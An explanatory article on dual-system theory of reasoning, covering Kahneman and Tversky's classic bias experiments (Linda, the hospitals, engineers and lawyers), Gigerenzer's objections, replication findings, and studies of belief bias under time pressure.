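# Dual-system theory and biased judgement under time pressure

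## What are System 1 and System 2?

Dual-system theory is a family of psychological accounts which hold that people reach judgements in two ways. System 1, or intuition, is thinking that runs by itself once triggered and needs little working memory; it is usually fast. System 2, or deliberation, is thinking that uses working memory to consider possibilities or apply rules step by step; it is usually slow. Working memory is the small mental store in which a person keeps, say, the carried digit while adding two numbers. Much of the theory's appeal is that it offers an explanation of why many people who can solve a problem still get it wrong, and why they tend to give the same wrong answer.

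### Two trays, and a bat and a ball

A player chooses one of two trays of red and white marbles, draws a marble blind and wins a prize if it is red. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. The small tray gives a better chance of winning, 10% compared with 9%, but many people prefer the large one. *Innumeracy and incentives*, a later study of the same kind of choice, reports that in a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Denes-Raj and Epstein, 61% of participants preferred 9 in 100 to 1 in 10, and 40% preferred the large tray even when it held only 7 red marbles.

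Nine red marbles seem to give a better chance of winning than one. The count is an *intuitive cue*, a feature of a problem that brings an answer to mind at once. The correct answer comes from a *rule*: the chance of winning is the number of red marbles divided by the total number of marbles. Someone who goes by the count alone is using a *heuristic*, a shortcut that answers a question from part of the relevant information. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick call this *attribute substitution*, because the person answers an easier question (which tray has more red marbles?) instead of the one asked.

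The resulting error is a *bias*, a systematic departure of judgements from a stated standard, in this case the rules of probability. Random slips, by contrast, would make people choose the wrong tray about equally often whether or not it had the larger count.

If the large tray held 11 red marbles instead of 9, the count would still favour it, but so would the rule, since 11 in 100 beats 10 in 100. A person who never thinks about proportions would therefore still answer correctly. The version with 9 is a *conflict problem*, in which the cue and the rule point to different answers, and the version with 11 is a *no-conflict problem*, in which they agree. Much of the research on intuition and deliberation depends on comparing the two.

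In the other standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the difference between their prices is $1.00, with the bat the dearer of the two. People have to work out the price of the ball. Almost everyone thinks first of 10 cents. Kahneman and Frederick, quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, explain that $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents" and that 10 cents is about the right size. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

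### Where the theory came from

The idea that people have two kinds of thought is very old. Its modern form owes much to a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the statement "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other." Only a card with an A and no 3 would make the statement false, so the answer is the A and the 7. About one person in ten chooses them. Most choose the A alone, or the A and the 3, the cards the statement mentions.

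In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans studied how people justified those choices. Evans (2008) recounts in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* that participants showed no awareness that they were matching cards to words. They justified their choices by citing the instruction to prove the statement true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious process had determined the choice and conscious reasoning had then justified it. Their paper was the first in reasoning research to mention dual processes in its title.

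Other psychologists arrived at similar divisions from different starting points. Epstein (1994), in *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, proposed a rational system and an emotionally driven "experiential" one, and cited conflicts between heart and head as part of the evidence. Steven Sloman, in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), distinguished an associative system, which works by similarity and by what has occurred together in the past, from one that applies rules to symbols. By 2004, Keith Stanovich could list 23 such theories, most with their own names for the two systems.

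Stanovich introduced "System 1" and "System 2" in a 1999 book as labels that favoured no particular theory, and he and Richard West used them again in a 2000 article that is often cited as their source. Kahneman and Frederick applied the scheme to probability judgements in 2002. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) brought it to general readers.

### Defining features and typical ones

Merging two dozen theories produced long lists of paired properties: fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, emotional and logical, evolutionarily old and new. Critics pointed out that these properties do not always occur together. For instance, people can follow a rule without knowing it, and they can reason consciously about something concrete. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, accepted much of this criticism. They kept very few properties in the definition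 and treated the rest as typical but not required.

| | System 1 (intuition) | System 2 (deliberation) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Runs autonomously; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; supports hypothetical thinking |
| Typical | Fast | Slow |
| Typical | High capacity, many things at once | Limited capacity, one thing after another |
| Typical | Nonconscious | Conscious |
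| Typical | Biased answers | Answers that fit the standard |
| Typical | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

"Autonomous" means that the process runs whenever its trigger appears, even if the person doesn't want it to. For example, a literate adult cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. The requirement for System 2 is linked to what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from what one believes to be true. To test the 10-cent answer, a person has to suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, work out the bat's price, and hold both figures in mind long enough to add them.

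A fast answer may still come from deliberation, because speed does not define System 1. Evans and Stanovich list the belief that fast thinking must be intuitive as a common fallacy about the theory. People can apply a rule quickly and carelessly, but this is still System 2 thinking, though of a poor sort, because applying the rule uses working memory. In studies of hurried judgement, response time therefore gives only indirect evidence about which process produced an answer.

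System 1 is a set of different processes rather than a single system. It includes inborn abilities, conditioned emotional responses and skills that became automatic through long practice, which have little in common except that they run without deliberate control. For this reason, Evans and Stanovich both dropped the word "system" and now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing. The older labels are still common, and they do little harm as long as they refer to two kinds of processing, not two places in the brain. Some psychologists doubt that processing divides into two kinds.

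### Neither system is always right or always wrong

Both intuition and deliberation can produce correct answers and mistakes. Evans and Stanovich call the popular belief that intuition causes every mistake and deliberation produces every correct answer perhaps the most persistent fallacy about the theory. With the tray of 11 red marbles, for example, intuition alone gives the right answer. Deliberation can fail when people use it to defend a choice they have already made, as the card puzzle suggests. It can also fail when people don't know the rule a problem requires, because thinking more may only lead them to apply the wrong method more carefully.

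How often intuition errs depends on the environment. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it offers useful cues that people have had long practice with and nobody is exploiting those who rely on them. In a hostile environment, people have no well-practised cue, so they rely on something only weakly related to the answer. An environment also becomes hostile when others work out which cues people respond to and arrange them for profit, as advertisers and supermarket planners do.

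By this measure, the laboratory is a hostile environment. Kahneman and his colleagues deliberately wrote problems in which the tempting answer differs from the correct one, because researchers can't tell which process a person used when both lead to the same answer. The 61% who wanted the large tray are therefore good evidence that the count influences people's choices, but poor evidence of how often intuition goes wrong on an ordinary day.

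### Taking turns or running together

Theorists disagree about how the two kinds of processing combine. On the *default-interventionist model*, which Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all hold in some form, intuition produces an answer first. The person may then replace that answer after deliberating, accept it after a cursory check, or keep it without deliberating at all. On this view, a person who picks the large tray has probably not compared the proportions.

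Sloman's model is *parallel-competitive*. Both processes start together, each arrives at an answer, and if the answers differ the person has to settle the conflict. Epstein's two systems also run in parallel. Sloman took the experience of holding two contradictory answers at once as a sign of two systems. For example, someone who picks the large tray may know that the odds are worse and still feel drawn to the nine red marbles. Evans and Stanovich reject Sloman's criterion and argue that two processes can conflict without the person believing both answers at once.

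The same mistake has a different explanation under each model. If intuition comes first and deliberation is optional, most errors occur because people don't check their intuitive answer. If the two run at the same time, many errors occur because people reach conflicting answers and follow intuition instead of the rule.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Some of the best-known evidence that the wrong answer comes first is from a test built around the bat and the ball. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, added two more problems to it and named the set the Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT:

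- If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the correct answer is 5.
- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The tempting answer is 24 days. The patch doubles on the last day, so the correct answer is 47.

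The solutions to the questions in Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test are easy to understand once explained. The test is meant to measure whether a person overrides the answer that first comes to mind. Frederick contrasts these questions with finding the square root of 19,163, where no number comes to mind, so there is nothing to override.

Several observations support that reading. When people answer wrongly, they mostly give 10, 100 and 24. On the written tests, people who answered 5 cents had often crossed out 10 cents beside it, and Frederick never saw the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would get the problem right, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer. People also do far better on a version with messier arithmetic, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana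 costs 13 cents more than the bagel. (The bagel costs 12 cents.) That comparison is the strongest evidence of the four because the arithmetic is harder but no answer comes readily to mind, so weak arithmetic cannot be the main reason people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong.

Frederick gave the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to 3,428 people, most of them American university students. A third got no questions right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the highest average, just over half the participants missed at least one question. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* argues that the CRT measures a tendency towards "miserly processing", or spending as little mental effort as possible, which intelligence tests do not capture in the same way. But the questions also need some arithmetic,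 and a low score does not prove that someone never stopped to check.

### What hurry should do

Deliberation usually takes longer than intuition, so the theory predicts that a short enough deadline will often cut deliberation off, leaving people to judge intuitively from the cue.

A little algebra shows what follows. Suppose that deliberation delivers the rule's answer in time with probability *d*. When it does not, the person follows the cue with probability *c* and picks the other option with probability 1 − *c*. The chance of a correct answer is then:

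- in a conflict problem, *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*)
- in a no-conflict problem, *d* + (1 − *d*)*c*

In an invented example, a cue is strong (*c* = 0.9) and a deadline cuts *d* from 0.8 to 0.4. Accuracy falls from 82% to 46% on conflict problems, but only from 98% to 94% on no-conflict problems, where it would not fall at all if people always followed the cue. If hurry just made people guess, *c* would be 0.5, and accuracy would fall from 90% to 70% on both kinds of problem. A general decline is therefore weak support for the theory. Evans and Stanovich similarly argue that added difficulty alone should produce random error, whereas the theory predicts more of one particular error.

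Researchers can also limit deliberation by filling up working memory, which is arguably a more direct test than a deadline because System 2 is defined by its use of working memory. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), Wim De Neys gave people a second task while they judged whether conclusions followed logically. The cue in such problems is whether the conclusion is believable. The extra task impaired correct reasoning when belief and logic conflicted, but not when belief favoured the correct answer, as dual-system theory predicts.

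The prediction for deadlines needs three further assumptions. The deadline must be short enough to interrupt deliberation, though the theory does not specify how short that is. People must also know the rule, or extra time will not help them. Finally, the algebra rules out intuition producing the rule's answer in a conflict problem. This is an instance of what psychologists call the exclusivity assumption, which more recent experiments have cast doubt on.

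## What did Kahneman and Tversky's experiments find?

Well before dual-system theory took its present form, psychologists had documented most of the errors it explains. In the early 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, then both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began giving people short written problems and comparing their answers with the rules of probability. They attributed the errors to heuristics rather than to two systems. Most of their participants were students filling in questionnaires, and almost none of the work involved time pressure.

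### The two hospitals

Kahneman and Tversky asked participants about a town with two hospitals. The larger delivers about 45 babies a day and the smaller about 15. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. Participants had to say which hospital would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys.

Kahneman and Tversky asked undergraduates to compare two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. The students were asked which hospital recorded more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because percentages vary more in small samples. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, their 1974 survey of the research, reports the answers of 95 students: 53 thought the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 the smaller. Their work on this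 kind of question first appeared in 1972, in *Subjective Probability*.

The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because the percentage of boys tends to be further from 50% in small samples. The chance of ten or more boys in 15 births is about 15%, while the chance of 28 or more in 45 births is about 7%. The smaller hospital should have about 55 days a year with more than 60% boys, and the larger about 25. Twenty-one students chose each hospital, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

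Kahneman and Tversky explained this by the *representativeness heuristic*, in which people judge how probable an outcome is by how closely it resembles the population or process it comes from. A day when 60% of the babies born are boys resembles the general population equally well at either hospital, so such a day seems equally likely at both. In another of their studies, people gave the same probability that the average height of a random group of men would exceed six feet, whether the group had 10, 100 or 1,000 members.

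### Engineers, lawyers and Bayes' rule

Resemblance also does not depend on the *base rate*, which is how common a category is before anything is known about the individual case. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful engineers and lawyers and written a short description of each. One group of 85 learned that the 100 consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Another group of 86 learned the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly a random selection, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 with no interest in politics, who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

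Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference that the mix should make. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that Jack is an engineer divided by the probability that he is a lawyer. The prior odds come from the mix alone, so they are 30/70 in one group and 70/30 in the other. The likelihood ratio, *R*, is how many times more common such a description is among engineers than among lawyers. Nobody knows *R* for Jack, but it is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's:

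(70/30 × *R*) ÷ (30/70 × *R*) = (7/3)² ≈ 5.44

However much weight people give to Jack's puzzles, the odds that he is an engineer should be about 5.4 times higher in the group with 70 engineers than in the group with 30. Someone who puts the probability at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) when there are 30 engineers should put it at about 84% when there are 70.

The average answers were 50% and 55%. The difference was too large to attribute to chance but far smaller than the rule requires.

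These participants could use a base rate when they had no other information. When asked about a person picked at random with no description, they correctly answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. Kahneman and Tversky also described a man named Dick as 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which gave no clue to his profession. The right answers were therefore still 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

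People neglected base rates even when they distrusted the description. In the same paper, 114 graduate students of psychology read about Tom W., an orderly, uncreative student with a taste for science fiction. A psychologist had supposedly based the sketch on projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous images. More than 95% of the students thought Tom more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group estimated that 7% of all graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities or education. The students making the predictions estimated that such tests would lead to the right field only 23% of the time. Their ranking of the fields by likelihood almost exactly matched another group's ranking by similarity to Tom (a correlation of 0.97).

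Bayes' rule also shows that the strength of evidence from a sample depends on more than proportions. Suppose two-thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one-third another, and red and white are equally likely to be the more common colour. Each red ball drawn doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them. A sample of four red and one white therefore gives odds of 8 to 1, while a sample of twelve red and eight white gives 16 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman report that most people find the smaller sample more convincing because 80% of it is red.

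### Nurses and doctors

Later researchers made the base rate much more extreme. In one widely used version, a sample contains 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and the description of one member fits the stereotype of a doctor. The prior odds that this person is a doctor are 1 to 199, so the person is more likely to be a doctor than a nurse only if the description is more than 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses. If it were ten times as common, a high ratio for a short description of someone's house and hobbies, the odds would be 10 to 199 and the probability about 5%.

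The extreme ratio lets researchers score each answer on its own. In the group with 30 engineers, it is reasonable to think that Jack is probably an engineer, since the description only has to favour engineers by more than 7 to 3, so Kahneman and Tversky could detect the neglect of base rates only by comparing two groups. With 995 nurses, someone who answers "doctor" has almost certainly given the base rate too little weight, if they believed that the description was accurate and that the person was chosen at random. Researchers can also make a no-conflict version by swapping the numbers.

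### A number from a wheel

A plainly irrelevant number can also influence an estimate. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They then judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the difference. Tversky and Kahneman called the effect *anchoring* and attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number, move in the right direction and stop too soon.

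They found a similar effect when people supplied their own starting point. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. Both groups had the same time limit, so the comparison shows the effect of the order, not of time pressure.

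### Lives saved and lives lost

Another experiment tested whether people's choices are consistent. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between these programmes:

- A saves 200 people.
- B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

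A second group of 155 had this choice:

- Under C, 400 people die.
- Under D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first group was told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The second group was offered the same programmes, described by the number of people who would die instead of the number saved. In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome, but in the second, 78% chose the gamble. Either preference is defensible, since the expected number of survivors is 200 under both programmes. The bias is the reversal between the groups, which only the wording could have caused.

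Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with *prospect theory*, their account of how people choose between risky options. People think of outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

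In an experiment from the same paper, people followed the rule of choosing an option that is better whatever happens once they could see that it applied. In two decisions presented together, 73% of 150 students picked a pair of options that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another pair would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases. When 86 other students saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

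### Linda

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problem concerns Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright woman of 31. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked participants whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

The second answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 10 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and 9 of those were feminists, the probability of being a bank teller would be 10% and of being a feminist bank teller 9%. Under the *conjunction rule*, the probability that two things are both true is never higher than the probability of either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that 85% of 142 undergraduates broke this rule. They then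 tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow it.

| Version of the Linda problem | Participants | Share favouring "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Choose the more convincing of two arguments, one from inclusion and one from resemblance | 58 undergraduates | 65% |
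| Rate each statement, with the first reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for a $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistical training | 36% |

Training helped only when the comparison was easy to see. In an earlier version, participants had to rank eight statements, including the two in question. Of the doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability, 85% broke the rule, compared with 89% of beginners.

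Expertise in the subject did not help either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a given condition was to have them. On average, 91% of the answers ranked a typical symptom together with a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone. For a blood clot in the lung, for instance, the typical symptom was shortness of breath and the rare one was partial paralysis. Of the 62 physicians who answered a question about how they had read "partial paralysis", 60 said they had not taken it to mean paralysis with no other symptoms.

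Interviews afterwards suggested that most of the untrained students had noticed that one group contained the other, but did not see that this settled the question. One of them accepted the rule and explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

### From heuristics to two systems

In 2002 Kahneman and Frederick, in *Representativeness Revisited*, restated these findings in terms of two systems. On their account, a heuristic works by attribute substitution, and an error results when System 2 does not correct the substituted answer. Applied to Linda, the account has four steps:

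1. Reading the sketch brings the stereotype of a feminist to mind, without any decision to compare Linda with it.
2. The question is about probability, for which no figure comes to mind. Similarity does come to mind, so the person judges similarity instead.
3. Linda is more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" seems more probable.
4. The person could still correct this by noticing that one group contains the other and treating that as decisive. If they don't, the intuitive answer stands.

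The evidence for the substitution is good. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", the same share that had called it more probable. Across the list of statements, the average ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98.

The evidence about the missing correction is weaker. Clearer wording and statistical training both reduced the error, as one would expect if they made correction easier. But the students who noticed the inclusion had already done part of the checking, and they kept their answer anyway. So did many who read the correct argument next to the one from resemblance. These students seem to have lacked rule knowledge (knowing when a principle applies and that it overrides other considerations) rather than effort.

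The same difficulty is greater in the hospital problem. Substitution explains why the two hospitals seem alike, but correcting the answer requires knowing how sample size affects variation, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people do not know this principle intuitively.

Anchoring fits the account even less well. The number on the wheel is not the answer to an easier question, and moving away from it step by step looks more like deliberation that stops early than like intuition. Kahneman and Frederick therefore left anchoring out of their definition of a heuristic. The disease problem also fits poorly, because each participant saw only one version and so had no conflicting answers to notice, and neither choice was an error in itself.

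### Gigerenzer's objections

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been the most persistent critic of this research. Gigerenzer (1991) summarised its results as a list of biases and a set of heuristics to explain them, and objected to both.

One objection was to the standard by which these answers were judged wrong. On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. Linda is a single person, so on this view statements about her have no probability, and people who rank the two statements "wrongly" have broken no rule. Gigerenzer also argued that the errors depend on the format of the question. When people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer of them give a higher number for feminist bank tellers. Finally, he complained that "representativeness" was too vague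 to be an explanation because it did not specify what goes on in people's minds.

A weakness of the engineer problem was that participants had only the experimenters' word that the descriptions were chosen at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, argued that people use a base rate only if they see the task as random sampling. When participants drew the descriptions themselves, their judgements moved closer to Bayes' rule. This suggests that some of the base-rate neglect in the 1973 study came from reasonable doubt about the set-up. But such doubt does not explain the answers about Dick, because a participant who doubted the sampling would have had equal reason to answer 50% when there was no description, and people did not.

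In a 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that their 1983 paper had already reported the effect of frequency formats. They attributed the effect to cues that make it easier to see that one group is part of another. For example, someone who pictures 100 women can see that the feminist bank tellers are some of the bank tellers. On this account, counts make the rule easier to notice but do not remove the competing intuition.

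Kahneman and Tversky also denied that biases disappear whenever people judge frequencies. In one of their 1983 experiments, they asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Their median was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of. The question was about counts and did not contain the word "probability", so Gigerenzer's objection to single cases does not apply.

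As for the standard, Kahneman and Tversky answered that most people find it meaningful to speak of the probability of a single event, even if some statisticians do not. The betting version of the Linda problem strengthens their case. A bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" wins, and can also win when that bet loses, so it is the better bet on any theory of probability. Yet 56% of the students preferred to bet on "feminist bank teller".

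Gigerenzer's complaint about vagueness has held up better. The economist Jason Collins reviews the exchange in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. He has little sympathy for the attempt to discredit the findings, but he considers vagueness the strongest of Gigerenzer's arguments. A theory that people judge by resemblance needs an independent measure of resemblance. The separate similarity rankings for Linda and Tom W. provide one, but many uses of the idea lack one.

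### Do the results hold up?

Another dispute was about wording. Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig had argued that people take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean the two groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman tested this in three experiments, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were in a given group, and some saw the less ambiguous wording "bank tellers and are feminists". The results for Linda supported Kahneman in two of the three experiments. The results for James, a rebellious young man from an artistic family who might be a Republican, an artist or both, supported him in only one.

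Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited online. Each participant estimated the size of only one group for each character. For Linda, the average estimate was about 10 bank tellers in 100, but 19 "bank tellers and feminists" and 20 "bank tellers and are feminists". James did not produce this effect. People estimated 18 Republicans, and 15 or 16 Republican artists depending on the wording. People therefore still make the error with Linda when they estimate counts and the wording is careful, at least when nobody compares the two groups directly, but they do not make it with every character.

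The conjunction fallacy also becomes less common when people have an incentive to answer correctly or can consult others. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave participants a small incentive for correct answers, and significantly fewer of them violated the conjunction rule than in Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study. Letting people consult one another reduced the errors much further, especially in groups of three. Charness and his colleagues concluded that such errors may matter little in real economic decisions. That seems right for decisions people discuss, but less so for those they make alone.

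The older problems about samples and sequences have replicated well. Psychologists repeated nine problems from the 1972 paper with 623 online participants, again under a registered plan, and found the original result in eight.

However, a result can replicate even if its original explanation is wrong. In one of the 1972 problems, people learned that 72 families in a city had six children in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl. They then estimated how many families had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two orders are about equally likely, but people gave lower numbers for the second, which Kahneman and Tversky explained by saying that it looks less random. They never asked the question the other way round. Psychologists who later did so concluded that people were responding to the direction of the comparison. Giving people the number for one order and then asking about another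 can suggest that the other is less common.

The evidence in Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* is much weaker for *priming*, the idea that a word or image can influence what people do next without their noticing. In a famous experiment, students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Other researchers failed to reproduce this result and several like it. The psychologists behind the blog Replication Index used published statistics to estimate how likely each chapter's findings were to replicate. The priming chapter scored 19, the lowest in the book; a score below 50 implies less than an even chance of replication. Kahneman admitted that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants, a mistake that he and Tversky had described in a 1971 survey of researchers. The failures weaken the book's claims about how easily trivial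 cues set off System 1. They barely affect the findings on Linda or the engineers, since those experiments did not rely on hidden cues.

### What the answers leave open

The classic experiments are good evidence of which answers people give, but much poorer evidence of how they reach them. Students could choose "feminist bank teller" for different reasons. One may give the first answer that comes to mind. Another might weigh both statements at length and decide that resemblance matters more, as the students who preferred the argument from resemblance apparently did. A third might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

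Correct answers are just as ambiguous, because the 15% who chose "bank teller" may have applied the conjunction rule, guessed, or found the answer obvious. To test whether deliberation affects the answers, researchers have to vary how much people can deliberate, for example by setting a deadline. Kahneman and Tversky did not do this in any of these experiments.

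## Does time pressure make judgements more biased?

Many time-pressure experiments use logical arguments instead of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. The intuitive cue in these arguments is whether the conclusion sounds true.

### Belief bias

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, even when told to judge only whether the conclusion follows. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. The usual test uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, so a valid syllogism can have a false conclusion if a premise is false.

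Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, gave 157 American students different types of syllogism, four of each, with no time limit.

| Example | Valid? | Believable? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candy is made of sugar. All lollipops are candy. So all lollipops are made of sugar. | Yes | Yes | 87% |
| All doctors have medical degrees. All college professors are doctors. So all college professors have medical degrees. | Yes | No | 62% |
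| All sea creatures can swim. All sea creatures live mostly in water. So all animals that can swim live mostly in water. | No | Yes | 50% |
| All cubes have six sides. All cubes have sides of equal area. So all objects with sides of equal area have six sides. | No | No | 89% |

The arguments about professors and sea creatures are conflict problems, because belief and logic support different answers. The sea-creature argument is invalid because its premises give no information about other animals that swim. Students answered 56% of the conflict problems correctly, compared with 88% of the no-conflict problems.

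Dual-system theory predicts that a deadline will increase belief bias, because people can tell at once whether they believe a conclusion but need time to work out whether it follows. In 2005 Evans and Curtis-Holmes tested this by giving people syllogisms either under the usual conditions or with a 10-second limit. The limit increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct answers, and both effects were substantial.

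### Bias or noise?

Time pressure could make people do worse because they follow the cue more often (bias) or because they answer more carelessly (noise). Comparing conflict and no-conflict problems can separate these explanations.

Suppose that unhurried people answer 30% of conflict problems and 95% of no-conflict problems correctly, and that each problem has two possible answers. If time pressure turns one answer in five into a random guess, accuracy rises to 34% on the conflict problems (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50) and falls to 86% on the no-conflict problems. If time pressure instead makes people follow the cue more often, accuracy falls on the conflict problems and stays the same or rises slightly on the no-conflict problems, where the cue is right.

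The gap between the two kinds of problem starts at 65 points. Answering some problems by coin flip narrows it to 52, while following the cue more often widens it. Noise alone therefore cannot explain a gap that grows under time pressure.

An unchanged gap is harder to interpret, because the effects of bias and noise on it can cancel out. Suppose a deadline makes people follow the cue more often, so that accuracy moves to 20% on conflict problems and 96% on no-conflict ones, widening the gap to 76 points. If 15% of all answers then become coin flips, accuracy becomes about 25% and 89%, and the gap returns to 65 points.

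The usual measure of belief bias works the same way. It is the difference between how often people accept believable and unbelievable conclusions, and random answers shrink that difference. The increase that Evans and Curtis-Holmes found is therefore evidence of more bias, not just more carelessness.

### Errors that hurry does not increase

The result does not extend to every kind of argument. In *Reasoning under time pressure*, Evans, Handley and Bacon (2009) gave people "if" statements and asked what followed from them. People drew fewer conclusions from statements they disbelieved, such as "If people exercise more, they gain weight" (an invented example), even when told to assume that the statements were true. In two experiments, time pressure did not change this effect, though it considerably reduced the number of conclusions people drew overall. Perhaps hurried people tended to answer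 "it doesn't follow" when they had not finished working a problem out.

Time pressure can even remove part of belief bias. Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, describes two ways in which belief might affect judgements of validity:

- *Response bias* is a greater willingness to accept believable conclusions, whether or not they follow.
- *Motivated reasoning* means reasoning better about conclusions one does not believe, perhaps because one looks harder for a flaw.

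Students in Robison and Unsworth's study accepted 69% of believable conclusions but only 37% of unbelievable ones. They also seemed better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable. They accepted 62% of valid arguments and 11% of invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, compared with 87% and 50% when it was believable.

However, comparing percentages in this way can make response bias look like a difference in reasoning. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, therefore used signal detection theory, a statistical method that measures people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones separately from their readiness to call any argument valid. They found that belief did affect how well people reasoned about complex syllogisms. This effect disappeared under time pressure and was absent in people with low cognitive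 capacity, so this part of belief bias seems to require effort.

*A diffusion model analysis of belief bias* (Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study in which extra time may have made people more likely to answer from belief. Such an effect would be hard to explain if belief always shaped people's first response and deliberation only corrected it.

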